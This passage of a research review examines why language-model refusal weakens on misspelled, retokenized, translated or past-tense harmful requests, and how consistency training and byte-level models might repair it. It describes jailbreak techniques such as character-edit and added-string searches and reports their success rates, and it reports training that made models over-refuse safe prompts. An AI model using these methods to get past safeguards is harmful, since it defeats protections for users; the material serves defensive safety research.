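Commercial models have improved a good deal since then. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, translated 47 harmful requests into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu and sent them to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10 percent of the requests in any language, and its highest rate was 17 percent, in isiZulu. An earlier study measured 83 percent in Kiswahili on a 2023 version of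 GPT-3.5 Turbo. With only 47 requests, Marx and Dunaiski could have missed a modest difference between languages. Said and Sani found mixed results for Hausa, which lowered GPT-5.1's share of safe replies by 15 points across all tenses but raised Claude's by 7.5.

Small open models still refuse far fewer harmful requests in languages with little web text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. The models refused 88 percent of harmful requests in the ten best-resourced languages and 44 percent in the six with the least web text. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found a similar drop in refusals, from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in four other languages.

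These failures don't clearly count against the segmentation explanation, because tokenizers also cut less common languages into more pieces. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites a finding by Petrov and colleagues that the number of tokens needed varies between languages by a factor of 2 to 15. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that models tend to be less accurate in languages with more tokens per word, but warns that these languages also have less training data. Either the extra tokens or the lack of training data could weaken refusal. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) hypothesizes that safety concepts attach only loosely to fragmented words, but says the effect has not been mapped.

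Some evidence suggests that the number of pieces a word is split into does not by itself determine whether a model refuses. According to *Tokka-Bench* (2026), Polish and Czech take between 2.2 and 3.7 tokens per word, depending on the tokenizer, compared with about 1.3 for English with a recent one. Misspelled English words took no more tokens than that in Peters and Martins' translation experiments. Yet refusal mostly held in Aziz and colleagues' ten best-resourced languages, which include Polish. A model has seen the usual pieces of Polish words many times, so splitting a word may do little to weaken refusal when the pieces are familiar.

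*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) statistically separated the effects of tokenization and a language's share of web text. It measured the strength of an internal direction linked to the model's assistant persona in 30 languages. The direction was weaker in languages with more tokens per character, but this relationship disappeared after controlling for share of web text. The number of tokens still helped to predict how closely the direction resembled the English one. Although persona differs from refusal, the same analysis would work on refusal rates.

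Ifebi and colleagues changed the wording of translated requests, but not the language or script, by translating each one back into English and then translating it again. In Hindi, this raised the share of requests that Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse from 15 to 48 percent. In Korean, it raised the share for another open model, Aya, from 14 to 51 percent. The number of tokens per word probably changed little, though repeated translation may have made some of the harmful content less clear. They also rewrote French requests partly in Cyrillic letters, which must have changed most of the tokens, and report a success rate of zero. Unfamiliar tokens evidently don't always lead to compliance, and a model may refuse text because it is unusual.

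Inside the models, failures in less common languages look much like those on retokenized English. Aziz and colleagues took the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in well-resourced languages and applied it to less common ones. It still separated them well in most languages, but harmful requests scored lower and so were less likely to trigger a refusal. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals. Wolf and colleagues had found the same kind of weakened signal, and a similar remedy, for retokenized requests. Because such different inputs produce the same symptom, a weak refusal signal in a misspelled request isn't enough to identify what weakened it.

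### The comparison still missing

The extra space and the past-tense questions show that refusal can fail without any change in how a request's words are split into tokens. The retokenization experiments showed that changing the split can also be enough on its own to make refusal fail. These results don't establish how much the changed split contributes when someone misspells a request.

The failures also have less in common than the coverage explanation suggests. An extra space changes how the reply begins, a historical question changes the apparent purpose of the request, and a translation changes nearly everything but the meaning. After the fact, one can attribute any failure to a gap in refusal training, so the explanation would be stronger if we could use it to predict which changes do the most damage. For example, it could account for why past-tense requests get through more often than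 future-tense ones if refusal data contained more requests about the future. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raise this possibility, but they also suggest that models treat questions about the past as more innocent, and they had no access to the training data to check.

A direct test would compare two kinds of misspelling that are equally easy to read, one that changes where the tokenizer splits the sensitive word and one that doesn't. Longer words make this possible because the tokenizer often splits them even when they are spelled correctly. With the five merges from the "garden" example, a single slip to a neighbouring key can either change the splits or leave them where they were.

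| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| gardener | garden, e, r |
| gardenet | garden, e, t |
| garfener | gar, f, e, n, e, r |

An experimenter would collect many such pairs for the sensitive words in a set of harmful requests, and ask people to restore the intended words to check that both spellings are equally readable. The two spellings should also be about equally common in web text, since models handle common mistakes better. The experimenter would try each version the same number of times, and would misspell harmless requests in the same ways.

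If misspellings that change how the word is split into tokens get past refusal much more often than those that don't, segmentation itself matters. If both kinds get past about equally often, most of the effect comes from the wrong letters or the unfamiliar look of the text. Even a clear difference would not settle the question, because "gardenet" keeps the token "garden" and so stays closer to what the model saw in refusal training. Splitting the correctly spelled word into six tokens would help show how much effect the extra splits have without a wrong letter.

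None of the experiments on refusal makes this comparison. As a control, Li and colleagues misspelled harmless words instead of sensitive ones, but this changed spelling and tokens together. David and colleagues selected typos by the number of tokens they produce, but used them only on ordinary prompts and measured angles, not refusals. Selecting typos the same way for harmful requests and counting refusals would supply half of the comparison.

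## Training refusal on resegmented prompts

Subword regularization helped translation systems cope with misspellings even when all their training text was spelled correctly. In late 2026, Wolf and colleagues tested whether it could also help refusal training cope with them. They trained a chat model on prompts split into tokens in many different ways, then gave it misspelled harmful requests. Earlier that year, Steger and colleagues had shown on harmless questions how much such training can change a model's sensitivity to its tokens.

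Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94 percent of the questions correctly. When a program searched for the retokenization of each question that most favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 6.1 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A copy fine-tuned on uniformly sampled retokenizations got 69.6 percent right under the same attack. Random retokenization lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 29.8 points but did not lower the accuracy of the copies trained on the most varied segmentations.

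Questions about letters probably exaggerate the effect, because splitting a token exposes the information needed to answer them. None of these questions called for a refusal.

### Splitting tokens at random

Steger and colleagues started from StochasTok, a method that Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) designed to help models with tasks such as counting the r's in "strawberry". It tokenizes a text as usual, then picks a token at random and replaces it with two tokens from the vocabulary that together spell the same thing. It repeats the replacement a number of times proportional to the length of the text. With the merges from the "garden" example, one split turns [garden] into [gar, den], and a second might give [gar, de, n].

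BPE-dropout reruns the merges and can produce pieces that aren't in the final vocabulary. StochasTok uses only existing tokens, so a developer can apply it to a pretrained model. Sims and colleagues trained a small pretrained model for 2,000 more steps with random splits, after which it learned their letter games almost perfectly.

StochasTok repeatedly splits tokens in two, so it can't produce every segmentation. Steger and colleagues give the example of "revolution" split into [re, vol, ution], which no series of two-way splits can produce if neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. StochasTok also samples some of the segmentations it can produce more often than others. When Steger and colleagues corrected the two problems separately, covering more segmentations made the model more robust to the search, while sampling the original ones more evenly made no significant difference. As with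 Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems, robustness depended on what the training had covered.

The model doesn't always need new training. Steger and colleagues put five solved examples in front of each question to Llama 3.1 8B, without changing its weights. Under the adversarial search, accuracy was 19 percent when the examples used canonical tokens and about 50 percent when they were split into tokens at random.

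They also have a little evidence on misspellings. They pretrained a model with 50 million parameters on randomly split text, then tested it on canonically tokenized questions containing various kinds of unusual writing. Accuracy rose from 29 to 41 percent on questions with keyboard slips and from 35 to 50 percent on historical spellings, but fell from 38 to 27 percent on abbreviations. The percentages imply about 40 questions of each kind, so the gain on keyboard slips is five questions. Overall accuracy fell by about one point.

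*Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applied BPE-dropout after pretraining at rates from 0 to 80 percent. Moderate rates tended to help, but high rates, which split words more, tended to hurt. The size of the effect varied between tasks.

### Random splits without training

Researchers in this field first used random splits as a defence that required no training. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) applied BPE-dropout to prompts before passing them to the model, to counter attacks that add an optimized string to a request. The attacker chooses that string for the effect of its particular token sequence, so changing the tokens may stop it from working. *SafeDecoding* (2024) reused the method as a baseline, skipping 20 percent of merges, so that "breaking" might become "break" and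 "ing".

A weakness of this defence is that it retokenizes every prompt, including plain harmful requests that the model would have refused in their usual tokens. Wolf and colleagues later found that random retokenization made OLMo-2-7B answer some such requests.

A dropout rate of 20 percent splits text much less than those retokenizations, each of which added at least 21 tokens to a request. Steger and colleagues applied BPE-dropout to a 15-word sentence with Llama 3's tokenizer and got an average of 0.75 extra tokens at 10 percent dropout and 3 at 25 percent. At these rates the defence probably does little damage to refusal, but it leaves most of an attacker's tokens intact. A higher rate would disrupt attacks more but would require a model that still refuses when its input is heavily split.

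### Why only the prompt should vary

Translation researchers varied the segmentation of both the source sentence and its translation. Sims and colleagues also trained their models to predict randomly split text. Wolf and colleagues prove that randomly splitting a model's input has different consequences from randomly splitting the text it is trained to predict.

Their first proposition concerns the text that a model learns to predict. Let X be a text, T the token sequence that a random tokenizer q draws for it, and P the model's probabilities. Then

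E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(· | X))] + E[KL(q(· | X) ‖ P(· | X))].

The left side is the training loss. The first term on the right is the loss on the text itself, counting every way of tokenizing it. The second is the tokenizer's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choice of tokens is. The third is zero only if the model chooses among token sequences with the same probabilities as the tokenizer. Training can reduce the first and third terms but not the second.

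Suppose the tokenizer encodes "garden" as [garden] or [gar, den] with equal probability. Even a model that assigns probability 1 to "garden" as the next word has an average loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, on that word, because it can't predict which segmentation the tokenizer will use. To reach that minimum, it has to write [gar, den] half the time. If the tokenizer chose evenly among all ten segmentations, the minimum would be log 10, or 2.30.

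The second proposition covers random splits in the prompt alone. Let Z be the prompt's text, t a random retokenization of it, and c(X) the canonical tokens of the reply X. Then

minimum of E[−log P(c(X) | t)] = H(X | Z),

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the reply that remains once the reader knows the prompt. Ordinary training has the same minimum. The tokenizer picks t by looking only at the prompt, so t contains no further information about the reply, and the correct reply is the same for every t. Varying the prompt's tokens therefore doesn't change what an ideal model should learn.

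Wolf and colleagues measured the difference by fine-tuning copies of OLMo-2-7B on prompts and replies that StochasTok had split at increasing rates. At one high setting, 92 percent of the tokens the model wrote departed from the canonical tokenization of its own text. When StochasTok split only the prompts, fewer than 0.1 percent did. Steger and colleagues found another drawback in their small pretrained model, whose perplexity on ordinary text rose from 30 to 53. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

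The second proposition describes the best possible model, given unlimited data. A few hundred training steps can still harm a real model's abilities, as they did in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

### Matching replies or internal states

Neither proposition covers how to teach refusal on retokenized prompts. Wolf and colleagues mainly used consistency training, which teaches a model to treat an altered prompt as it already treats the original. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had already tested it on harmful requests disguised by role-play, added text or a long list of harmless requests.

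Irpan and colleagues compared two versions. In the first, the model learns to give the disguised request the same reply it gave the plain one. In the second, it learns to produce the same internal activations on both prompts, at the tokens they share at the end. They trained each model only on requests that it refused in plain form and answered in disguise, which gave between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The table gives percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with DPO for comparison. The last two columns cover harmless prompts that look harmful.

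| Training | Disguised harmful requests answered | XSTest prompts answered | Harmless prompts in jailbreak style answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Matching replies | 2.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Matching activations | 52.2 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 83.7 | 63.8 |

Matching replies almost eliminated the harmful answers, but the model also began to refuse a quarter of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The training data contained no harmless prompts, and Irpan and colleagues expected adding some to reduce these refusals. Even without them, the open model Gemma 3 27B refused fewer harmless prompts. Its harmful answers fell from 76 to 11 percent, and it still answered 89 percent of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, down from 97.

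Most of these disguises leave the words of the request intact, so consistency training can restore refusal even when tokenization didn't cause the failure. Its success on retokenized prompts therefore doesn't by itself show that tokenization caused those failures.

Wolf and colleagues adapted both versions. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a reference, gave it the canonical prompt c, and gave the model in training a random retokenization t of the same prompt. For the output version, the reference also wrote a reply y of up to 128 tokens. The quantity to reduce is

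D_output = Σⱼ KL(p_ref(· | c, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) ‖ p(· | t, y₁…yⱼ₋₁)),

which compares the two models' predictions at each position j of that reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference begins a refusal 95 percent of the time and the other model only 40 percent. If we count just those two possibilities, refusing and not refusing, the first position adds 0.70 to the sum. It adds nothing once the two models agree. On a harmless prompt, the same formula pulls the model toward the reference's helpful answer.

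The internal version compares the vectors h at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers ℓ:

D_internal = average over ℓ of ‖hℓ(t) − hℓ,ref(c)‖² / ‖hℓ,ref(c)‖².

Dividing by the squared length keeps the later layers, where vectors are longer, from dominating. Matching at the last token also avoids the problem that most positions in a retokenized prompt have no counterpart in the original, which has fewer tokens.

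The program sampled 5,600 prompts for training, 1,547 of them harmful requests from AdvBench and the rest ordinary instructions. Only 320 of the harmful requests were distinct, so each appeared about five times. For every prompt, the program generated eight random retokenizations, which were on average 3.6 times as long as the canonical version. To save computation, it trained on only the canonical version and the two retokenizations where the model differed most from the reference.

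### Refusal repaired, at some cost

The next table compares these methods on OLMo-2-7B. Retokenized requests are 200 AdvBench requests not used in training, each split into the tokens that Geh and colleagues' search found most damaging for the model being tested. The last three columns give accuracy on the MMLU exam, school mathematics problems and an instruction-following test. All figures are percentages.

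| Training | Unsafe replies to retokenized requests | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Exam | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 6.5 | 59.7 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| Reference replies, canonical prompts only | 32.5 | 10.2 | 57.7 | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| StochasTok on prompts and replies | 20.5 | 10.8 | 50.3 | 65.0 | 50.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0 | 23.5 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 49.7 |
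| Consistency, matching outputs (KL) | 2.0 | 6.8 | 55.8 | 79.0 | 63.6 |
| Consistency, matching internal states | 3.8 | 6.4 | 55.5 | 77.6 | 55.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning and consistency training repaired refusal about equally well. The supervised model was trained on a dataset's answers to ordinary instructions instead of the original model's own answers, and it lost more accuracy than the consistency-trained model on all three tests. Wolf and colleagues relate this to earlier evidence that models forget less when trained on their own outputs.

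The difference in over-refusal is less certain than it looks. The 23.5 percent for supervised fine-tuning comes from one training run, and two further runs gave 9.2 and 11.0 percent. The 6.8 percent for output matching is an average over three runs, one of which gave 9.7 percent. Consistency training still has the lower over-refusal rate, but the difference is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

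Wolf and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters of the same rank as Li and colleagues', using a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. Adapters trained on retokenized prompts lowered unsafe replies to 12 or 20 percent, depending on how the prompts were split, compared with 49 percent for an adapter trained on canonical prompts. All of these models refused about 9 percent of the safe XSTest prompts. A small adapter can therefore prevent many unsafe replies, at least on retokenized text, without the general refusal that Li and colleagues saw. This adds to the evidence that Li and colleagues' result came from their training data.

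The side effects were worse on two smaller models. Output matching cut unsafe replies from 32 to 0.5 percent on Llama 3.2 3B and from 38.5 to 9.5 percent on Gemma 3 4B, but both models lost more than 20 points on following instructions. Llama also refused 19 percent of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 6. Matching internal states at the last token lowered Gemma's mathematics score by 54 points and Llama's exam score by 29. Gemma's refusals of safe prompts fell to 3 percent, but 29 percent of its answers to them were degenerate text, such as one token repeated, so the low refusal rate does not show that it handled safe prompts well.

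A variant that also matched internal states across the reply did better. It reduced unsafe replies about as much as output matching did, and neither small model lost more than 14 points on any test.

### Deep splits and harmful prompts

The training worked only when the splits were deep and some prompts were harmful. The table shows how OLMo-2-7B performed without each of these conditions. Length is the average number of tokens in a training prompt relative to its canonical version.

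| Training prompts | Method | Length | Unsafe replies to retokenized requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmless only | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.3 | 41.0 |
| Harmless only | Supervised fine-tuning | 3.1 | 33.0 |
| Harmless only | Matching outputs | 3.6 | 31.5 |
| Harmful and harmless | Matching outputs | 1.3 | 16.5 |
| Harmful and harmless | Matching outputs | 3.6 | 2.0 |

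Splitting training prompts more finely probably helps because the attack finds requests that are heavily split. In an earlier run, those requests had on average 2.7 times as many tokens as the originals. A training prompt with only a third more tokens still contains mostly whole words, so the model gets little practice with text that broken up. Applying StochasTok to both prompts and replies shows the same trend. At its mildest setting, 37 percent of retokenized requests got unsafe replies, compared with 4.5 percent at its strongest, where prompts and replies had 3.3 times as many tokens.

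Without harmful prompts in the training mixture, the refusal probe still missed most of the attacked requests. Training on harmless prompts alone did make the model process retokenized text more like ordinary text, even when the text was harmful. On the attacked requests, it removed about three quarters of the last-layer difference between the internal vectors for the retokenized and canonical versions. But the share of these requests that the probe labelled as harmful only rose from 32 to 33 percent. When the mixture included harmful prompts, the probe labelled 92 percent as harmful after output matching and 98 percent after internal matching.

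The difference that remained after training on harmless prompts evidently included the signal that refusal depends on. A model can match the reference perfectly on harmless prompts without preserving that signal, because it never has to refuse them. For the same reason, applying subword regularization to a general instruction dataset is unlikely to repair refusal.

Internal matching reduced unsafe replies to 3.5 percent even when only 10 percent of the training prompts were harmful. But training without the harmless prompts produced a model that refused 47 percent of ordinary instructions and 61 percent of the safe XSTest prompts.

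With output matching, training on more retokenizations of each request did not make up for having fewer requests. Using Llama 3.2 3B, Wolf and colleagues reduced the 320 harmful requests to 40, cut the harmless ones in proportion, and drew eight times as many retokenizations of each to keep the number of training examples the same. When the models' words were sampled at random, 21 percent of replies to retokenized requests were unsafe, compared with 2 percent after training on the full set. The reduced set without extra retokenizations gave 6 percent, so adding them increased the share of unsafe replies. The variant that matched internal states along the reply stayed below 3 percent throughout.

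### Misspelled requests

This training changed how prompts were split into tokens but not how they were spelled. To test whether it also helped with misspellings, Wolf and colleagues made eight random letter substitutions in each of the 200 test requests, tokenized the results in the usual way, and generated responses by always choosing the most probable next token.

| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Unsafe replies to misspelled requests (%) |
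|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Matching outputs | 0.0 |
| Matching internal states | 1.0 |
| Matching outputs, harmless prompts only | 26.5 |

The two models trained on retokenized harmful and harmless prompts refused almost every misspelled harmful request without declining misspelled text in general. Output matching left refusal of misspelled ordinary instructions unchanged and raised refusal of misspelled safe XSTest prompts by 6.4 points. Li and colleagues' models failed this check for over-refusal. However, Wolf and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which missed between 7 and 31 percent of refusals on misspelled prompts and missed the most in the models that appeared to refuse least. The true increase may be larger than 6.4 points.

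This is the best evidence so far that misspelling and retokenization break refusal in a related way. The segmentation explanation predicts this result, since the training used only unfamiliar tokens. But the coverage explanation can also account for it if, as Zheng and colleagues conjecture, models process both kinds of request as misspelled text.

A simpler possible explanation is that the models had more practice at refusing. The training and test requests both come from AdvBench, and each harmful training request came up about five times. Wolf and colleagues trained a control on the same mixture with canonical prompts only, but they report misspelling results only for the four models in the table, which don't include it. On retokenized requests, the control gave unsafe replies 32.5 percent of the time, not far below the untrained model's 40 percent, so extra practice helped little there.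 We don't know whether it helps more with misspelled requests, which can keep many of their words intact. If the control also refused nearly all of them, the misspelling result would provide no evidence about tokenization.

Another useful experiment would do the reverse, training on misspelled requests and testing on retokenized ones. If refusal training transferred in both directions, that would strengthen the case for a common cause, but it wouldn't show whether the cause is the tokens or the garbled look of the text.

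Subword regularization, the remedy used in translation, may not work for refusal training. Its closest equivalent here, training on retokenized harmless prompts, left the model slightly more likely to answer misspelled harmful requests (last row of the table). The increase of 7 points, or 14 requests, comes from a single training run and could be partly chance. A word-overlap score for answers to misspelled harmless prompts fell by about the same amount in every model, trained or not. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that the model learned to read misspelled text better without learning to refuse misspelled harmful requests.

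### Attacks that search for a weakness

A rate of zero in 200 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent. If every request had that chance of getting through on each new misspelling, at least one of 100 misspellings would succeed 78 percent of the time. Wolf and colleagues didn't repeat the random substitutions in this way, but they tried two attacks that search for text that gets an unsafe reply. Charmer substitutes up to 20 characters in the request, and BEAST adds a string of 40 tokens to the end. The table gives the percentage of requests that got unsafe replies when they ran each attack's search separately on each model.

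| Attack | Model | Untrained | Matching outputs | Matching internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer (character edits) | OLMo-2-7B | 50.0 | 41.6 | 46.7 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 48.0 | 17.0 | 36.5 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 8.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| BEAST (added string) | OLMo-2-7B | 65.5 | 81.6 | 45.5 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 41.0 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 73.5 | 24.5 |

Matching internal states reduced the success of added strings on all three models, while matching outputs made two of them more vulnerable. Irpan and colleagues found the reverse, that matching outputs protected better. Wolf and colleagues suggest that internal matching suits retokenization because the two prompts are the same text, so a model need not represent them differently. A disguised request, by contrast, contains text that the plain one lacks.

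The Charmer results are more relevant to misspelling. After output matching, OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe replies to requests with eight random substitutions, but it gave unsafe replies to 42 percent of requests when a search could choose up to 20 edits. The training protected the model well against random typos but only slightly against misspellings chosen to get past refusal, though the larger number of edits may explain part of the gap.

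## Models that read bytes

Byte-level models have no subword vocabulary, so a misspelling cannot break up a familiar token. Comparing one with a subword model on misspelled harmful requests would therefore test the segmentation explanation directly. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, but researchers have tested byte-level models on misspelled versions of ordinary tasks and built several models that would make it possible.

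### From bytes to patches

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, while a letter in many other scripts takes two or three. A byte-level model needs a vector for each of the 256 values and for a few special symbols.

ByT5, the byte-level model from the translation experiments, runs its whole network on every byte. This takes a lot of computation, because a text has on average 4.4 times as many bytes as Llama 3 tokens. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) introduced BLT, a model that reduces the computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small network turns the bytes of each patch into one vector, a large network processes these vectors, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. The large network does most of the computation, but it runs only once per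 patch.

A separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters decides where patches begin. It reads the text from left to right and estimates how uncertain each next byte is, using the entropy

H(i) = −Σ p(v | earlier bytes) × log₂ p(v | earlier bytes),

where the sum runs over all possible values v of byte i. A new patch starts wherever H(i) exceeds a threshold. Predictable stretches of text therefore form long patches, and unpredictable ones form short patches.

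These patches reintroduce a kind of segmentation, which a misspelling can change. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 2 bits and "gard" is followed by "e" 95 percent of the time and by one other letter otherwise. The entropy at the fifth letter is then about 0.29 bits, so the patch continues. In "gardne" the fifth letter is "n", and "gardn" was very rare in the small model's training data. If the model gives eight letters equal probability of coming next, the entropy at the sixth letter is 3 bits and a new patch begins there. The word is now split into two patches, [gardn, e], instead of one. This follows from the method, though Pagnoni and colleagues did not measure how often it happens.

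The disruption is more limited than with BPE. Whether a patch starts at a given byte depends only on the bytes before it, so a misspelling can't change earlier boundaries. With BPE it can, as when swapping the last two letters of "garden" also separated "gar" from "d", although those letters were correct.

BLT also retains something like a vocabulary. To the vector for each byte, it adds vectors for the strings of three to eight bytes that end there. The last byte of "garden" therefore comes with a vector for the whole word, while the last byte of "gardne" comes with vectors for strings that the model has seldom seen. (The vectors sit in a table of fixed size, so unrelated strings sometimes share one.)

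A byte-level model can resemble a subword model even more closely. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the open subword model Olmo 3 7B into a byte-level one, using less than 1 percent of a typical pretraining budget. They trained the part that places patch boundaries to copy the original tokenizer's cuts, which it did with more than 99 percent accuracy. They also kept the original token vectors and added to each byte the vector of the longest token that ends there. With the small vocabulary from the "garden" example, the last byte of "garden" would get the vector for the token "garden", while the last byte of "gardne" would get only the one for "e". A misspelling therefore disturbs Bolmo in much the same way as it disturbs a subword model.

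Speed has been the main obstacle to wider use. Minixhofer and colleagues noted in December 2025 that all leading language models still used subwords. BLT writes its replies one byte at a time. In *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026), Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues describe a version that writes blocks of bytes in parallel. They estimate that this cuts memory traffic during generation by more than half, and by up to 92 percent with some loss of quality. Their model divides its input into patches as BLT does, so the change gives no reason to expect it to read misspelled requests differently.

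### Misspellings in ordinary tasks

Pagnoni and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter BLT with a model of the same size that was trained on the same data but used Llama 3's tokenizer. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 16 times as much data. The test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

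| Change to the text | Subword model, same data | BLT | Llama 3.1, more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| One character in ten dropped | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Repeated characters | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| All capitals, with spaces between letters | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |

BLT did better than a subword model trained on the same data on every kind of noise, by about 8 points on average. Its advantage was smallest on dropped characters, the kind of noise most like misspelling. Dropping characters lowered the subword model's score by 25.3 points and BLT's by 22.4, so BLT's loss was still nearly nine tenths as large. Llama 3.1 did about as well as BLT on most of these tests, which suggests that a subword model can gain similar robustness from training on more text.

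A more controlled comparison comes from Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*. They trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each, using the same design, starting values and data sources but 14 different tokenizers. One of these was ByT5's, which turns text into bytes, with no patches. They then wrote simple questions that most of the models could answer, such as the number of days in a week, and native speakers altered them in realistic ways in five languages. The measure was the relative drop in accuracy,

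(clean accuracy − accuracy on altered questions) / clean accuracy,

which allows for the fact that some models did better than others to begin with. The table gives the drop in percent. TokenMonster is a subword tokenizer with a vocabulary of 32,000 that its developer trained only on English.

| Change to the question | Bytes | TokenMonster | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, keyboard slips | 19 | 22 | 18 |
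| English, typos | 17 | 8 | 15 |
| English, deleted characters | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| English, spelling mistakes | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Turkish, keyboard slips | 13 | 15 | 24 |
| Turkish, typos | 11 | 9 | 17 |
| Turkish, spelling mistakes | 10 | 4 | 22 |

In English, reading bytes gave no advantage on keyboard slips or typos, but some advantage on deleted characters and common spelling mistakes. Across all kinds of English noise, the byte model lost 14 percent of its accuracy, compared with an average of 15 percent. The benefit was clearer in Turkish, which builds long words from many endings. The English figures are imprecise because the benchmark averages only 28 English questions per kind of change, so a difference of two percentage points is less than one question.

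TokenMonster's results suggest that a subword vocabulary can be fairly robust. It limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. For example, many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster unifies them. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its robustness, though the model also had the lowest accuracy on clean questions.

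The fixed training budget put the byte model at a disadvantage. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model but 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. In a separate comparison of four models trained on equal amounts of text, Altıntaş and colleagues found that the amount of text affected accuracy on clean questions but didn't explain the differences in robustness.

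In one of their examples, 6 of the 14 models no longer answered the question about the number of days correctly when "week" was replaced with "weak", even though both words are whole tokens. As with "garden" and "harden", one wrong letter can mislead a model without adding any tokens.

The largest advantage for bytes is in programming. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters on Python code and tested them on coding problems. For each of four kinds of change, they rewrote every problem in five ways and counted it as solved only if the model solved all five versions. They then averaged the results across the four kinds.

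| Model | Original problems solved (%) | All five altered versions solved (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 32.9 | 14.9 | 45 |
| Byte | 26.2 | 18.7 | 71 |
| Mixed training, reads bytes | 32.9 | 19.1 | 58 |

The byte model solved fewer of the original problems but kept far more of its score when the problems were altered. But the changes affected function names, formatting, syntax and the wording of the instructions, so this was not mainly a test of misspelling. Changes to formatting, such as spaces and indentation, produced the largest gap.

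The model in the last row trained on tokens for 90 percent of its examples and on raw bytes for the rest, with markers distinguishing the two. It matched the subword model on the original problems, and its score fell less on the altered ones. A model can therefore gain some of the robustness that comes from training on bytes without training mostly on them.

### The missing experiment

None of these tests involved harmful requests, and BLT and the *TokSuite* models are base models without refusal training. The type of tokenizer has affected how well safety classifiers handle altered words, but those results don't measure refusal.

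The experiment would compare two models that differ only in how they read text. An experimenter would train both to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, using the same correctly spelled examples for each model. Including harmless requests would guard against the over-refusal that Wolf and colleagues saw after training on harmful prompts alone. The experimenter would then give both models the same misspelled requests.

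The two models may not refuse clean requests equally often, so the comparison should use each model's own clean rate, as *TokSuite* does for accuracy:

loss of refusal = (refusal rate on clean requests − refusal rate on misspelled requests) / refusal rate on clean requests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the subword model refuses 98 percent of clean harmful requests and 78 percent of misspelled ones, while the byte model refuses 85 and 77 percent. The two models refuse misspelled requests at almost the same rate, but misspelling eliminates 20 percent of the subword model's refusals and 9 percent of the byte model's. Wolf and colleagues had less need to adjust for refusal rates on clean requests, because every version of their models that they rechecked refused at least 97 percent of the held-out harmful requests in ordinary tokens.

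The experimenter would also have to check that both models understand the misspelled text, because a model that misreads a request can look safer than it is. Asking both models harmless misspelled questions with known answers would test their comprehension and show whether either model refuses anything misspelled.

Training a second pair of models on the same requests, with some misspelled, would make the predictions easier to tell apart. The misspelled requests would have to include harmless ones with ordinary answers.

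| Model | Spelling in refusal training | Loss predicted by the segmentation explanation | Loss predicted by the coverage explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | clean | large | large |
| Byte | clean | small | large |
| Subword | some misspelled | small | small |
| Byte | some misspelled | small | small |

The explanations predict different results only for the byte model with clean refusal training. The results for the other three models show whether the experiment works. For instance, if the subword model with clean training still refused misspelled requests, there would be no failure to explain.

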